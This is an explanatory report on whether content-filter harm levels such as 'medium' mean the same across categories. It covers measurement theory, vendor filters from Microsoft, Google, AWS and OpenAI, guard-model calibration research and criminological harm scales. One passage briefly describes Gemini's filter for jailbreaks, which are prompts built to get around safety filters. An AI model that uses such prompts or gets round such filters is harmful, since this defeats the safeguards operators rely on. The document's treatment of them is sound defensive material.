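# Can harm levels such as "medium" mean the same thing across harm categories?

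## What a harm level is and what it would be for two levels to match

A harm level is one of a few ordered grades, usually a word such as low, medium or high, that marks how harmful a piece of content is. Companies that run chatbots and social platforms attach these grades to text and images, and researchers use them to label data and test models. Grading schemes typically divide content into harm categories (harassment, sexual content, self-harm, dangerous instructions and so on) and grade the content in each category separately, using the same few words. The shared words do not establish that medium harassment is about as harmful as medium dangerous instructions, though they suggest it.

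The content filter that Microsoft supplies with the AI models on its cloud has four categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) and four levels (safe, low, medium and high). Under hate, which includes harassment, "medium" covers insults and mockery, and Microsoft's example is a remark that old people belong in nursing homes and should not work with computers. Under violence, "medium" covers instructions for attacking a person, and the example advises the reader to kill a stranger in another city. According to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, the filter's default setting is "medium" in all four categories, so the same setting blocks both examples. Blocking both may well be right, but not because both are labelled "medium".

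That setting is a threshold, the level from which a system acts. A low threshold blocks more than a high one, although Microsoft's own guide calls the low setting "least restrictive" and the high setting "most restrictive", the reverse of the behaviour it lists for them. Somebody chooses the threshold, and changing it does not change the levels. MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy*, which connects Microsoft's classifier to other companies' software, sets the default threshold to "low" for all four categories. A text at level "low" therefore passes under Microsoft's defaults and fails under MuleSoft's.

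Severity is how bad the harm is, whereas the levels in Google's *Safety settings* measure how likely the content is to be harmful. Microsoft's *Harm categories* defines a severity level by "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content". By this definition, levels should match across all four categories because they measure the same quantity. But Microsoft describes the levels separately for each category, and none of the descriptions compares levels across categories. The levels correspond to a scale from 0 to 7, on which 4 and 5 are "medium". The example text at 5 is a one-line mention of consensual sex under sexual content and the murder advice under violence. These may still match, since showing a crude tip may have much smaller consequences than the act it describes. But someone would have to compare the consequences of showing each text, and giving both a 5 does not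 do that.

### Order without distance

Numerals like these may show only an order, even though they look like quantities. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the operation that produces them. If the operation only finds which of two things is greater, the scale is ordinal, as with the hardness of minerals. An ordinal scale gives no information about the distances between its levels, so any relabelling that preserves their order is as good as the original.

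Stevens also proposed testing a scale by asking how far one can transform its values while it still serves its purpose. Microsoft offers a trimmed version of its scale that returns only 0, 2, 4 and 6, for safe, low, medium and high. If we square these values to get 0, 4, 16 and 36, and move the blocking threshold from 4 to 16, the filter blocks exactly the same texts. For blocking, then, the scale is ordinal, and we can't infer from its values that "high" at 6 is three times as bad as "low" at 2.

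This affects averages most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user has three medium posts and another has two low posts and a high one. If low, medium and high are scored 1, 2 and 3, the first user has the worse average, 2 against 1.67. If they are scored 1, 2 and 10, which keeps the order, the second user has the worse average, 4 against 2. The median post is medium for the first user and low for the second under either scoring. Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal scores, since they are often useful in practice, but warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal.

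People who grade harm often accept this limit deliberately. In *AI Harmonics*, a framework for ranking harms found in AI incident reports, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue for ordinal severity because precise scores, where they exist, are frequently arbitrary or inconsistent. Annotators can put harms in order more easily than they can score them precisely, but ranking one kind of harm against another still requires a single order that covers both.

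### Why two orders do not make one

Suppose raters sort a set of harassment posts from mildest to worst, then do the same with a set of dangerous instructions. Even if they make no mistakes, they won't know how the posts compare with the instructions, or even whether the mildest instruction is worse than the worst post. Minerals can be ranked by hardness in a single order because any mineral can be tested to see whether it scratches any other. A single order for both kinds of harm likewise requires someone to compare posts with instructions.

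Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or welfare into one ranking, has an exact version of this problem, which is whether one person's welfare can be compared with another's. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) distinguish two assumptions. Both apply to harm levels if we replace "person" with "harm category" and "welfare" with "severity". Here u(x, i) is the number that item x receives in category i.

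- *Ordinal and non-comparable:* the numbers carry the same information after one replaces each u(x, i) with φᵢ(u(x, i)), where φᵢ is any increasing function and may differ from category to category.
- *Ordinal and comparable:* the numbers carry the same information only if one applies the same increasing function φ in every category.

Suppose "medium" is 2 in both harassment and dangerous content. Under the non-comparable assumption, we can add 5 to every number for dangerous content and leave the harassment numbers alone. The order within each category stays the same, but a medium insult is still 2 while a medium instruction is now 7. If we subtract 5 instead, the medium instruction is −3. All three versions carry the same information, so the original tie was a result of the labelling and carried no information. Under the comparable assumption, any change to the numbers applies to both categories,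 so the tie holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* makes the same distinction. Separate transformations rule out comparisons between people, while a shared transformation makes comparisons of level meaningful.

Reading "medium" as the same amount of harm in every category assumes that harm levels are comparable across categories, and that assumption needs evidence. Narens (1981) makes the general point that anyone who assumes a type of scale implicitly makes empirical assumptions about the thing measured.

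*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) describes a test of medical chatbots that grades several categories of risky answer from 0 to 5, with separate anchors (written descriptions or examples of what a level covers) for each category. Among directives about treatment, "stop your insulin" anchors level 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse anchors level 1. Because severity is "ordinal, not additive", the overall score is the highest level in any category and not the sum. Taking the highest level avoids any claim about the distances between levels, but it assumes that a 4 in one category is worse than a 3 in another, which ordering the levels within each category does not establish. The assumption is easier to defend here than in a general filter, because the scale maps onto an established set of categories for harm to patients, so the anchors at least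 aim at the same kind of outcome.

### Underlying severity and cut points

Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial for psychologists, describe a common model of ordered answers that helps explain where harm levels come from. The model assumes a continuous quantity that nobody observes directly, and a few cut points divide it into bands, one for each grade. (They call the cut points "thresholds", but this report uses that word only for the level at which a system acts.) Three cut points give four grades, and the bands need not be equally wide.

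*Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of suicide-risk measurement, divides the continuous self-harm score from OpenAI's moderation service into four ordered levels (indicator, ideation, behavior and attempt), with cuts at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. The researchers chose these values by eye from a chart of how scores were distributed at each level, and they report that no fixed cut cleanly separates neighbouring levels. The score is a classifier's output, used as a proxy for severity, and the level assigned to a given score depends heavily on the researchers' judgment about where to cut. Cuts chosen this way for self-harm give no guidance on where to cut a score for hate.

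In this invented example, two categories share a scale of underlying severity that runs from 0 to 10.

| Level | Harassment | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | below 2 | below 3 |
| Low | 2 up to 4 | 3 up to 6 |
| Medium | 4 up to 6 | 6 up to 9 |
| High | 6 and above | 9 and above |

*Invented cut points. Each band includes its lower end and stops short of its upper end.*

An item of severity 5 is "medium" if it is harassment and "low" if it is dangerous content. The two "medium" bands do not overlap, so every piece of "medium" dangerous content is worse than every piece of "medium" harassment. The levels can also reverse the order of severity, since harassment at 6.5 is "high" while dangerous content at 8.5 is "medium".

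Real raters are not this tidy, and the model allows for it. Suppose that their impressions of the item scatter around 5 in a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 (also invented). The share who grade it medium as harassment is the part of the curve between the cut points at 4 and 6:

Φ(6 − 5) − Φ(4 − 5) = 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. Graded as dangerous content, the item comes out low for Φ(6 − 5) − Φ(3 − 5) = 0.84 − 0.02 = 82% of raters, and medium for about 16%. A single pair of ratings could thus agree on "medium" by luck. The difference between the categories shows up in the proportions.

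The example assumes that both categories share a single severity scale, which is the point in doubt. Some harms may have no common unit. Even where a common scale exists, fitting the model to each category separately will not reveal it, because the model does not determine the zero of the hidden quantity and the analyst has to set it by convention. One convention puts the first cut point at zero. Jackman, in *Models for Ordered Outcomes*, calls this choice "highly arbitrary" and attributes it largely to programming convenience. Under this convention, "low" begins at 0 for both harassment and dangerous content, whatever the content is like, so the match does not show that "low" is equally severe in both.

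A level also isn't always a band of severity. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), annotators graded harmful videos as low, medium or high, and the rule was to record medium when one annotator chose low and another chose high. Some medium labels therefore reflect moderate harm while others reflect disagreement between annotators, and no choice of cut point can separate the two.

### Same rank, same amount, same action

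"Medium matches medium" can mean three things.

**Same rank** means that the two levels hold the same place in their own categories' orders. In the invented example, medium is the third of four grades in both categories, so the ranks match. Using the same ordered labels in every category guarantees this. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which presents a moderation system for chatbot answers, defines a safe level and levels 1 to 4 for each of 11 topics, including profanity and weapons, so level 4 is the top for both. It also derives every topic's levels from seven common dimensions, such as whether an answer discusses, instructs or endorses, and whether it targets individuals or groups. This makes the levels alike in kind, but it does not show that the worst profanity does as much harm as the most usable weapon instructions, because the dimensions mostly grade how an answer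 treats its topic rather than how bad the topic's outcomes are.

Two levels match in the sense of **same amount** if they cover the same range of underlying severity, which requires the same cut points. The levels in the example do not match in this sense. Items within matching levels can still differ in severity, since even within harassment, medium runs from 4 to almost 6.

**Same action** means that the two levels give equal grounds for the same response. Suppose the operator of the invented filter has good reason to block anything of severity 6 or more, whatever its category. Then the operator should block all medium dangerous content and allow all medium harassment. The two medium levels therefore match in rank but not in amount or action.

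Two levels can also represent the same amount of harm without warranting the same action. Google suggests that a developer writing dialogue for a video game may want to allow more content from its "dangerous" category because of the nature of the game. Such a developer could judge a threat and an insult equally severe and still block only the insult. Conversely, a company could define "medium" in every category as the point where blocking does more good than damage. Medium would then warrant the same action in every category by definition, though the amount of harm might differ widely between categories.

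The kind of match that matters depends on the task. A moderator who works through a queue of harassment reports, worst first, needs only the order within harassment. Moderators who switch between queues may also find matching ranks convenient, because "high" is then the top level in each queue. When a single queue mixes categories, the order within each category is not enough. Sorting by level would put the invented harassment example at 6.5 ahead of the dangerous content example at 8.5.

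An analyst who compares categories needs each level to mean the same amount of harm in every category. If a platform finds equal numbers of medium items in harassment and in dangerous content, it can conclude that the two problems are equally serious only if medium items are equally severe in both. Adding up harm across categories requires more, because a sum depends on how far apart the levels are. As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, a common order permits comparisons of levels but not of gains.

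An engineer who sets one threshold for every category needs the levels to match in the "same action" sense. With the invented cut points, a threshold of "medium" blocks harassment at 4.5 but lets dangerous content through at 5.5. Raising it to "high" blocks harassment at 6.5 but lets dangerous content through at 8.5. To block both categories from 6 upwards, as intended, the engineer has to set "high" for harassment and "medium" for dangerous content. MuleSoft's software allows a separate threshold for a category, and one of its sample configurations lets low-severity discussion of self-harm through but blocks any violence that the classifier flags.

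## Find out whether the level reports probability or severity

All of these comparisons depend on levels measuring severity. In several widely used filters, "medium" instead reports the probability a classifier assigns to a text belonging to a harm category, and mild text can get a high probability. Anyone comparing levels across categories should first check which of the two the levels report, because equal probability levels correspond to equal harm only by accident.

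### Google's two scores

The Gemini API, one of the services through which Google offers its Gemini models, rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and blocks content based on that probability alone. Google gives the example of two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might be rated more likely to be unsafe, even though a reader might consider the second more severe. The API could then block the milder sentence and allow the more severe one.

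The API has adjustable filters for five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the safety filters. "High" for a jailbreak means that the prompt is probably such an attempt, whether the user wants a rude joke or help making a weapon. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are off by default, so the levels have no effect until a developer turns a filter on. Separate protections against the most serious material, such as content that endangers children, are always on.

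Google's enterprise platform has the same categories except jailbreaks, and its filters are also off by default for recent models. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes two scores from 0 to 1 for each category. The probability score reflects how likely a response is to involve the harm, and the severity score reflects how harmful the response might be. Google divides both scores into the same four levels, so a response can be "high" in probability and "low" in severity for the same category. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives friendly insults as an example of high probability with low severity, and medical or historical discussions that mention violence as an example of low probability with high severity. Google defines severity as the degree of potential harm "should the content be harmful", so a low probability doesn't lower the severity score.

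The enterprise platform also offers two blocking methods. PROBABILITY uses only the probability score. SEVERITY, the default, uses both scores and blocks when either reaches the chosen level. Even at its most lenient active setting, SEVERITY blocks a friendly insult that has high probability and low severity, so developers can't use it to block on severity alone. To do that, they have to use a restricted setting that returns the scores without blocking anything, and then write their own rule. Google's web console, where developers can set the same thresholds by hand, uses only probability. Google's older *SafetySetting* reference page lists probability as the default method for the API too, but Google no longer updates that page.

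### What the sample outputs show about cut points

Google's guide to the enterprise filters includes two sample outputs for blocked responses. For one, the developer told the model to be as mean as possible and asked for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe, and the filter blocked the response as harassment. In the other, the filter blocked a response as dangerous content, but the guide doesn't include the prompt.

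| Sample | Category | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubbed toe | Harassment | 0.716 (medium) | 0.308 (medium) |
| Other response | Dangerous content | 0.954 (high) | 0.434 (medium) |
| Other response | Hate speech | 0.110 (negligible) | 0.285 (low) |
| Other response | Harassment | 0.111 (negligible) | 0.190 (negligible) |
| Other response | Sexually explicit | 0.229 (negligible) | 0.091 (negligible) |

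*Scores from Google's samples, rounded here to three decimals. The stubbed-toe response had probabilities near zero in the other three categories.*

The dangerous content is "high" in probability but only "medium" in severity. At the setting that blocks only "high", the default method would still block it because of the classifier's confidence. The hate speech scores show the opposite case. If the developer blocks hate speech from "low" upwards, the default method blocks this response because its severity is "low", while a filter that uses only probability would not block it for hate speech.

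The samples also help narrow down the cut points, since each must lie between two scores with different levels. If all categories share the same severity cut points, "medium" begins above 0.285 and no higher than 0.308, and "high" begins above 0.434. For probability, "high" begins between 0.716 and 0.954. On these assumptions, a response can reach medium severity with a score well below the middle of the scale, so it would be wrong to read "medium" as "about 0.5".

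We can't tell from the samples whether the categories share cut points. Invented cut points of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.8, applied to both scores in every category, would reproduce every level in the table. But so would a scheme, also invented, in which medium severity begins at 0.25 for harassment and at 0.5 for hate speech.

According to the guide, Google rounds the scores to one decimal place, although the samples show many more digits. The severity scores for hate speech in one sample and harassment in the other both round to 0.3, yet one is "low" and the other "medium". The cut points must therefore differ between these two categories if Google assigns levels from the rounded scores, but they may be the same if it uses the full scores.

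A developer can check whether categories share a cut point between "low" and "medium" by running many texts through the filter and noting, for each category, the highest score rated "low" and the lowest rated "medium". The cut point lies between those two scores. If one category has a "low" at 0.4 and another has a "medium" at 0.35, their cut points differ. The filters must be on, or set to return scores without blocking, because the "off" setting returns no ratings. Even if the cut points are equal, a severity score of 0.4 may not stand for the same amount of harm in both categories.

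### Amazon, OpenAI and Jigsaw

Amazon's filter for AI applications also grades confidence. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the filter classifies each text by confidence as none, low, medium or high, so a text with high confidence for hate is likely to be hateful. The same words also name the filter's strength, but in the opposite direction. A "low" filter blocks only high-confidence content, while a "high" filter blocks content rated low confidence or above.

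You also can't tell what a score measures from its name alone. AWS's *Score definitions* describes a "severity score" that takes one of six values from 0 to 1. Amazon stresses that this score is not the model's certainty, but defines it as how strongly the content matches the criteria for a category, which is different from how much harm the content does. A schoolyard insult could match the definition of an insult perfectly and score 1, while a partial answer about a serious crime could score 0.4 under misconduct. Those scores would not show that the insult is more harmful.

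OpenAI runs a free moderation service that scores text and images in 13 categories. *Moderation* defines each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags only violence. The 0.86 means that the image very probably depicts violence, whether mild or severe. The choice of categories does give some information about severity, since "graphic violence" and "threatening harassment" have their own scores.

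Users can easily mistake probability for severity. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks whether a sexual content score of 50% and above means pornography or a woman in a short skirt. The score can't be used to tell, because a blurred pornographic image could score 50% and a clear but much tamer image 95%. This may partly explain why the suicide-risk study found no clear cutoffs in OpenAI's self-harm score.

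Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, runs Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity and related attributes. There are competing accounts of what its scores mean:

- Google's *commentanalyzer api*, the technical definition of the service, describes the standard score as the level of confidence in the label.
- *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) uses a more concrete reading, on which 0.7 means that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic.
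- Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reject that reading. They argue that the score corresponds neither to severity nor to agreement among annotators, and point out that Jigsaw normalises it on a dataset in which half the comments are toxic, unlike any real platform. (Calibration, which would give the number a firmer meaning, comes later.)

The score does not measure severity under any of these interpretations. Even under the 7-in-10 interpretation, a comment that everyone finds slightly rude would score 1, and a coded threat that only three in ten readers recognise would score 0.3.

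Perspective will close at the end of December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with switching to another service. Its scores will remain in the research literature, where Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. They also report that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a log of changes. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The meaning of a fixed threshold can therefore change when the model is retrained. OpenAI warns that users may need to recalibrate their thresholds after its upgrades, whereas Google says that it doesn't update the enterprise filter for a model version it has already released.

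### Whether confidence tracks severity

The distinction would matter less if classifiers were always more confident about worse content. Yin and colleagues tested this in March 2025 with 988 chatbot responses, each with a severity level from 1 to 4 under BingoGuard's topic-by-topic rubrics. They gave the responses to guard models, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the word "unsafe".

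For two of the models, LlamaGuard3 and the researchers' own BingoGuard, the average probability was above 0.9 at every severity level, so a threshold of 0.9 would do little to separate mild from severe content. LlamaGuard3's averages didn't rise steadily from level to level, and neither did those of a third model, MD-Judge, which was less confident overall. BingoGuard's averages followed severity better.

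The researchers then checked whether each model's probabilities put responses to the same query in order of severity, using 279 queries that had several responses of different severity. The order was wrong for 56 queries (20%) with LlamaGuard3, 70 (25%) with MD-Judge and 80 (29%) with BingoGuard. The probabilities contain some information about severity, since random ordering would fail on half the queries with two responses and on more of those with three or four. But BingoGuard had the most queries out of order even though its averages looked best, so averages are a poor guide to how a model will rank individual texts. Some of the mismatches may come from the severity labels, on which human annotators did not fully agree.

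How often each model detected unsafe responses gives a different picture.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| MD-Judge | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

*Share of responses at each severity level that the model labelled unsafe, from Yin and colleagues.*

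Detection rises steeply up to level 3, then flattens or falls slightly. The low rates at level 1 are not all errors, because level 1 includes material such as official statistics and news reports, which many safety policies treat as safe. For that reason, the researchers left level 1 out when training BingoGuard to tell safe content from unsafe.

These rates also limit what the averages above 0.9 can mean. LlamaGuard3 labelled only 10.2% of level 1 responses unsafe. If a model says "unsafe" only when that word has a probability above one half, its average over all level 1 responses can be at most

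0.102 × 1 + 0.898 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The averages above 0.9 must therefore describe mainly the responses that the models flagged. So severity strongly affects whether a guard model flags a response, but among flagged responses the model's confidence is a poor guide to severity. A moderation team that sorts its queue of flagged content by score therefore won't reliably see the most severe content first.

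Yin and colleagues suspect the training is responsible. Guard models typically learn from examples marked only safe or unsafe, so training pushes their confidence towards 1 for any clear violation, minor or major. The models in this test are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the same explanation would apply to any classifier trained on two labels. When the researchers trained BingoGuard to predict the severity level as a separate task, it reached an average F1 score (an accuracy measure that counts both missed and wrong labels, with 100 as perfect) of 78.4. GPT-4o, given five examples, reached 54.3.

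### A check for any scale

A buyer can start with the vendor's definition of the level. "Likelihood" and "confidence" indicate probability, "magnitude" and "consequences" indicate severity, and "match" indicates fit to a definition. The definition has to be for the exact product and interface, as Google's console and enterprise API show. It also has to cover every category in use. For example, the newer version of Google's text moderation service returns a confidence score for every category but a severity score for only some.

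The buyer can then test the definition with short texts that vary in severity and in how clearly they belong to the category. For harassment, the texts might look like this.

| Invented test text | If the level reports probability | If it reports severity |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and mild: "You're an idiot." | High | Low |
| Clear and severe: an explicit death threat | High | High |
| Unclear and mild: "Nice haircut, genius." | Low | Low |
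| Unclear and severe: "I know where your daughter waits for her bus." | Low | High |

*Expected results for an ideal scale of each kind.*

The insult and the remark about the daughter are a useful pair because a probability scale and a severity scale should rank them in opposite orders. One pair is weak evidence, so the buyer should write about a dozen for each category and ask a few people who haven't seen the scores to confirm which text in each pair is worse and which is the clearer case. Numerical scores work better than levels, since four levels produce many ties.

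If the clear, mild text scores higher in at least 10 of 12 pairs, the scale probably doesn't report severity. A scale with no tendency either way would produce that result only about 2% of the time. The check can't distinguish a confidence score from a score like Amazon's, which measures fit to a definition, because both would probably produce the same pattern. With either kind of score, the buyer will need severity ratings from another source before comparing categories. If the worse text scores higher in nearly every pair, the scale passes for that category, and the buyer should keep the pairs and rerun them whenever the vendor changes the model.

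## Choose what the categories are to be compared on

A scale that passes this test for both harassment and dangerous content measures severity in each, but perhaps not the same kind. Raters could grade harassment by how much it distresses the target, and dangerous instructions by how many people they could injure. It would then be unclear what a comparison of the two "medium" levels measured.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a comparison as involving two items and a consideration on which they are compared. One career can be clearly better than another for financial stability while neither is better for sense of purpose. Some philosophers hold that a comparison makes no sense until someone specifies the consideration. Calling two harms "equally severe" is similarly incomplete without a consideration, and the choice of consideration can change which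 harm is worse.

In one invented case, a man posted an intimate photo of his former partner a year ago, and copies still circulate. In another, a scam has taken $50 from each of 10,000 people and is still running.

| Basis of comparison | Intimate photo | Scam | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to each victim | Months of shame and fear | $50 | Photo |
| Number affected | 1 | 10,000 so far | Scam |
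| Reversibility | Nobody can recall every copy | Banks can refund the money | Photo |
| Urgency | Most of the harm has happened | New victims every hour | Scam |
| Deserved punishment | Depends on the law and on intent | Depends on the law and on intent | Unclear |

*Invented cases.*

Deserved punishment is an imperfect measure for comparing harm across categories, because it depends on more than harm. *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, by von Hirsch, explains that the seriousness of a crime combines its harmfulness with the offender's culpability. Someone who reveals a stranger's address by mistake may do as much harm as someone who does it out of spite, but deserve less punishment. Lawmakers and courts have already ranked very different acts by punishment, and the index described in the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the crime harm index?*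 uses the starting points for sentences as its measure of harm. But on von Hirsch's theory, the penalty should follow from the seriousness of the crime, so anyone who infers harm from penalties assumes that lawmakers have already compared the harms correctly.

The law also has gaps in covering online content. Some new online-safety offences have no sentencing guidelines, and the index weights them by "near" offences, according to the Centre's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* Someone has to decide which offences are near. Much of what a content filter grades is also legal.

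### What people consider when they rank harms

In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (2021), Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues studied how people decide that one online harm is worse than another. Over ten months they interviewed 40 experts and 12 ordinary social media users. Of the experts, 35 worked on content moderation and policy, and the rest included a lawyer, a police officer and mental health researchers. Each participant sorted 20 cards from most to least severe, with ties allowed, and explained the choices aloud. Each card named a category, such as hate speech or animal abuse, and gave brief examples in words, because showing real material would have been unethical and sometimes illegal.

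From these explanations the researchers derived four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect severity:

- **Perspective:** whether the harm falls on the target or on someone who sees the content.
- **Intent:** whether the harm seems deliberate.
- **Agency:** whether the person harmed had a choice.
- **Experience:** what the person judging has lived through.
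- **Scale:** how many people suffer, or how many attack.
- **Urgency:** how soon someone has to act.
- **Vulnerability:** whether the victims are, for example, children or members of a marginalised group.
- **Sphere:** whether the harm happens in public or in private.

Their findings also describe a ninth, the medium, since 27 participants thought images and video worse than text.

Participants mostly agreed on which end of each dimension made a harm worse, but they disagreed about sphere, with some considering public abuse worse and others private abuse. They found it harder to rank harms when dimensions conflicted. Most ranked direct harm to one child above coordinated attacks on many adults, giving vulnerability more weight than scale. Ordinary users, on average, ranked the promotion of self-injury and eating disorders lower than industry experts did. Some participants reasoned that viewers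 can choose whether to act on such content, while others stressed the urgent physical danger. Scale could make attacks on either groups or individuals seem worse. Some participants ranked hate speech above bullying because it targets whole groups, but one expert considered a flood of messages against a single person "very severe".

The participants ranked whole categories, and the researchers did not analyse the rankings statistically, so we can't tell from the study whether medium harassment matches medium harm in any other category. The study does show why an instruction to "rate severity" is too vague. Two raters can agree on every fact of a case and still rate it differently because one gives more weight to agency and the other to urgency.

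### Proposals for a common basis

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should judge the severity of their effects on people by scale, scope and irremediability. Scale is how grave the effect is, scope is how many people it reaches, and irremediability is how hard it is to restore those people to a situation at least as good as before. A company that can't deal with everything at once should start with the most severe effects and those that would become irremediable if it waited.

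The test covers three of the candidates in the table above but gives no weights for combining them. The photo is worse on scale and irremediability, while the scam is worse on scope, so the test doesn't establish which is more severe. The Principles also treat severity as relative to the other effects a company has identified, so "severe" at one company may not mean the same thing as "severe" at another.

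Von Hirsch and Jareborg proposed a single basis in *Gauging Criminal Harm* (1991), which was meant to help set sentences for crimes as different as burglary and assault. They ask how far a crime typically lowers the victim's living standard, by which they mean the resources and capabilities that ordinarily help someone to live well, including health, dignity and privacy as well as money. Burton (2007), in *Criminalisation*, sets out the method, which has four steps:

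1. Describe a typical case, with a victim who is neither unusually vulnerable nor unusually resilient.
2. Identify the interests affected. The choices are physical integrity, material support and amenity, freedom from humiliation, and privacy and autonomy.
3. For each interest, decide which level of living standard the crime damages. The guiding question is "How has your year been?", since a day would exaggerate most harms and a decade would hide them.
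4. Convert the level into a grade of harm.

Greenfield and Paoli (2013), in *A Framework to Assess the Harms of Crimes*, build on this scale but rename the grades.

| Living standard damaged | Von Hirsch and Jareborg's grade | Greenfield and Paoli's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: subsistence, or bare survival | Grave | Catastrophic |
| Level 2: minimal comfort and dignity | Serious | Grave |
| Level 3: adequate comfort and dignity | Upper-intermediate | Serious |
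| Level 4: quality of life well above adequate | Lower-intermediate | Moderate |
| Little or no effect at any level | Lesser | Marginal |

"Grave" and "serious" appear in both sets of grades, one level apart. Even when two scales share a basis, a reader has to check the definitions to match their levels.

### Two cases, step by step

For the harassment case, suppose a forum user posts a teacher's home address and falsely accuses her of wrongdoing. Strangers abuse her online for two months, some come to her door, and she loses a few weeks' pay. For the dangerous-content case, suppose a chatbot gives a man working instructions for disabling his neighbour's brakes. He follows them, and the neighbour crashes, spends a week in hospital with broken bones and takes several months to recover. We treat both victims as typical, which completes step 1. Steps 2 to 4 might give these results.

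| Interest | Harassment | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|
| Physical integrity | Not affected | Level 3 |
| Material support and amenity | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Freedom from humiliation | Level 3 | Not affected |
| Privacy and autonomy | Level 3 | Not affected |
| Worst damage to any interest | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Grade of harm | Upper-intermediate | Upper-intermediate |

*Invented cases and ratings. Level 1 is the worst. Grades are von Hirsch and Jareborg's.*

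Published examples help place the ratings. Greenfield and Paoli suggest level 3 for an assault whose victim needs hospital treatment and temporarily lacks an adequate standard of living. For privacy, von Hirsch and Jareborg put a burglary that leaves the home largely undisturbed at level 4 and one with ransacking at level 2. Having strangers come to the door for two months plausibly falls between the two. Von Hirsch and Jareborg also put the humiliation of rape at level 2, and the teacher's humiliation, though public and prolonged, is less severe.

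The two cases match on this basis, but the match depends on several choices. Greenfield and Paoli count psychological injury together with physical injury, so the harassment could reach level 2 and outrank the crash if the typical target of such a campaign develops severe anxiety that lasts most of the year. If the typical victim of sabotaged brakes dies, the dangerous content moves to level 1.

The method also leaves open how to treat the man's decision to follow the instructions. The chatbot's answer injures nobody until a reader acts on it, whereas the forum post exposes the teacher as soon as it appears, though strangers add to the harm. Von Hirsch and Jareborg consider discounting some harms that depend on a later choice, such as drug use that follows from trafficking, but offer no formula. Greenfield and Paoli apply no discount, because they regard how much such harms should count as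 a value judgement for policy-makers. A filter's builder has to decide whether a level describes the harm if someone acts, which keeps severity separate from probability, or the harm to expect after allowing for the chance that nobody does.

### How well the living standard works

Burton tried the method on four kinds of photography without consent: photographing a child playing in a park, photographing a topless bather on a public beach, filming up a skirt in a shopping centre, and photographing a housemate in the shower. Burton expected the last two to rate as worse, but the method put every case at level 4. Yet all four jurisdictions compared (Queensland, New South Wales, New Zealand and Canada) made it a crime to photograph the housemate but not the child or the bather.

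This tie is partly due to how Burton applied the method. Burton rated the child's photo level 4 because it would not affect the child's living standard over a year, but the original table classes such harm as "lesser", not level 4. Still, a scale that covers everything from murder to burglary has little room to distinguish milder harms. A content filter would have the same problem, since many insults that a moderator would want to tell apart would barely affect anyone's living standard over a year.

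Paoli and Greenfield's *Harm* reviews other objections to the method. Bagaric objects that it has no underlying moral theory, and Ryberg that it has no clear concept of probability. The method also covers only ordinary crimes with individual victims. Greenfield and Paoli's framework extends it to companies, governments and the environment. For a company or government agency, they replace living standard with the ability to carry out its mission, so a threat to the organization's survival is "catastrophic".

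They also rate how often each harm occurs, from "rarely" to "always", and combine this with severity to set priorities. In their matrix, a grave harm that occurs rarely has medium priority and a moderate harm that occurs persistently has medium to high priority, so priority levels like these shouldn't be read as severity levels.

With this extension, Greenfield and Paoli can compare harms between people, or between government bodies, but they have no common scale for comparing damage to a person's living standard with damage to an agency's mission. This matters for a filter that covers both harassment, which mostly hurts individuals, and instructions for attacking a computer network, which may mostly hurt an institution. One could trace the institution's losses to the people who depend on it, but the data are often missing.

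### The case against any common basis

Converting all harms to one unit in effect gives no weight to whatever that unit can't measure. Paoli and Greenfield cite two drug-policy researchers, Caulkins and Reuter, who ask what common unit could cover both battered children and burglaries. A more radical objection is that some pairs of harms have no exact order, even when everyone agrees on the basis for comparison and knows the facts.

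The philosopher Joseph Raz describes a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. For harms, the argument uses a small worsening instead. Here A is the harassment of the teacher, B is the crash, and A+ is the same harassment with one more day of abuse.

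1. Neither A nor B is worse than the other.
2. A+ is worse than A.
3. A+ is not worse than B, because one more day doesn't settle the comparison.
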